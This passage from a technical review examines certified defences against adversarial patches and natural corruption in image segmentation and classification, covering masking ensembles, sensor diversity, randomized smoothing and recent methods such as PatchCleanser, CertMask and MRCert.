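Wider columns make each vote more accurate but let the patch affect more votes, so certified accuracy peaks at an intermediate width. Segmentation needs more context than classification, since a narrow column may be enough to recognize a ship but not to label everything around it.

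Training on incomplete images can recover some of the loss. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, applied a masking defence to traffic signs. With a normally trained ResNet-50, the defence certified only 4.8 percent of the test images, because a mask over the centre can hide the digits that distinguish speed limits. Training the network on masked images raised the certified share to 60.0 percent, while clean accuracy with the defence fell from 96.1 to 93.7 percent. Members of a segmentation ensemble might improve similarly if each were trained on its own columns, though training cannot help them detect a pedestrian whom the mask completely hides.

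Choosing visible pixels at random works much less well against patches. *MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) does this for road segmentation with a camera and a depth sensor. Each vote uses a random sample of pixels from both, and the guarantee holds as long as the attacker changes no more than a certain number of pixels, wherever they are. If a patch covers 1 percent of a camera image, a random sample of 100 pixels has only a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 percent, chance of avoiding it. For most samples to avoid it, each could contain at most 68 pixels. Columns can show a fifth of the image because a patch is in one piece.

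Members could also use different sensors. If one member used a camera, one used lidar and one used radar, and a printed pattern affected only the camera, T would be 1 and three votes would satisfy the theorem. The lidar and radar members would still have to label the scene well without colour, and the guarantee would fail if the attacker's object also disturbed the lidar or radar.

### Natural damage

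The proof puts no condition on what the patch contains, so it also covers natural damage within the size limit, such as a spot of mud on the lens. But with five copies, the guarantee covers only one such area. If an attacker adds a patch elsewhere, the mud and the patch together may touch four of the five copies, and guaranteeing the label would then require nine copies.

The guarantee is narrower when damage covers a large area. In the benchmark by Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues, a single damaged tile covers at least 3 percent of the image, and half the tiles are damaged on average. Noise on that scale reaches every copy, so the proof can't guarantee that the labels match those of the clean image. It still guarantees that adding a patch to the noisy image can't change a label where the predictions for all the copies agree, but that label may already be wrong. For example, the model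 might mistake a snow-covered road for a sidewalk in all five copies.

Noise and snow will probably also make the copies disagree more often, which would leave fewer certified pixels in recovery and cause more false alerts in detection. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* that earlier certified detectors for image classification fail when the masked copies disagree or the model misclassifies the image. Their method, HiCert, can certify some of these images.

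A study of another kind of certificate suggests that the loss could be large. In *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*, Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021) tested classifiers with guarantees against small changes to the whole image. Under blur and weather effects, the average size of change that these classifiers could provably withstand fell by up to 56 percent. Other models still classified the weather-damaged images well, so those images weren't too difficult.

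*Filtered-ViT* (Khanal, Faid and Narayan, 2025), also on classification, comes closest to testing masking against both natural and adversarial corruption. Its method suppresses unusual pixels with a filter, then takes a vote over a transformer's predictions on partly hidden copies of the image. On ImageNet, with four patches each covering 1 percent of the image, robust accuracy was 46.3 percent, compared with 31.2 percent for a similar system without the filter. The paper also tests two medical scans with natural artefacts. An ordinary transformer misclassified a pacemaker as a lung mass in 74 percent of trials, compared with 36 percent for Filtered-ViT. On a brain scan, the error rate fell from 85 to 58 percent.

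Two scans are very little evidence, and the ordinary transformer had neither the filter nor the vote, so the comparison can't show which of them helped. The filter may also weaken the guarantee, because it runs before the masking and can use an attention map of the whole image, so a patch might influence even the copies that hide it. Nobody appears to have tested demasked smoothing itself on noise, snow or glare. A simple start would be to run it on the noisy tiles of the segmentation benchmark and count the certified pixels.

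### Certified defences since 2022

No later certified patch defence for segmentation appears to have been published as of December 2026. Most of the progress has been in image classification. Masking reduces accuracy much less there, because a classifier can often recognize a dog with part of the picture hidden, while a segmentation model must also label the hidden pixels. *PatchCleanser* (2021) hides parts of the image with one mask and then two, and checks whether the predictions agree. For patches covering 2 percent of the image, it certified 62.1 percent of ImageNet images and had a clean accuracy of 83.9 percent.

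*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a set of masks chosen so that several cover each possible patch position. It reports up to 13.4 percent higher certified accuracy than PatchCleanser, with almost no loss on clean images. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses images that may already contain a patch. It proves that PatchCleanser's usual check can't certify an image once a patch has changed the undefended model's label. Using up to four masks at a time, MRCert achieved 35.1 percent certified accuracy on such images from ImageNet, for patches 16 pixels wide.

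Two defences handle more than one label per image. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) certifies classifiers that list several objects in an image without locating them. ObjectSeeker, published in the same year as demasked smoothing, gives object detectors guaranteed protection against patches that hide objects, but it assumes a single patch. *DisPatch* (2025) found that ObjectSeeker performed significantly worse on images with several patches.

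Newer guarantees for segmentation cover small changes spread over the whole image. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of the image and takes a vote on the label of each pixel. Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues (2022), in *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification*, give the standard result that a label is safe against changes smaller than σ · Φ⁻¹(q), where σ is the strength of the noise, q is the probability that a noisy copy gets that label, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in colour values. With σ = 0.25 and q = 0.99, the limit is 0.58 on a colour scale from 0 to 1. Turning a single black pixel white is a change of 1.73, so this guarantee does not protect against a patch.

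Majority voting with a provable guarantee can also be slow. In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) cite a version that took 1,204 seconds per Cityscapes image. They instead build networks whose output can change only a limited amount when the input changes, and certify a 1024 by 1024 image in less than 0.1 seconds.
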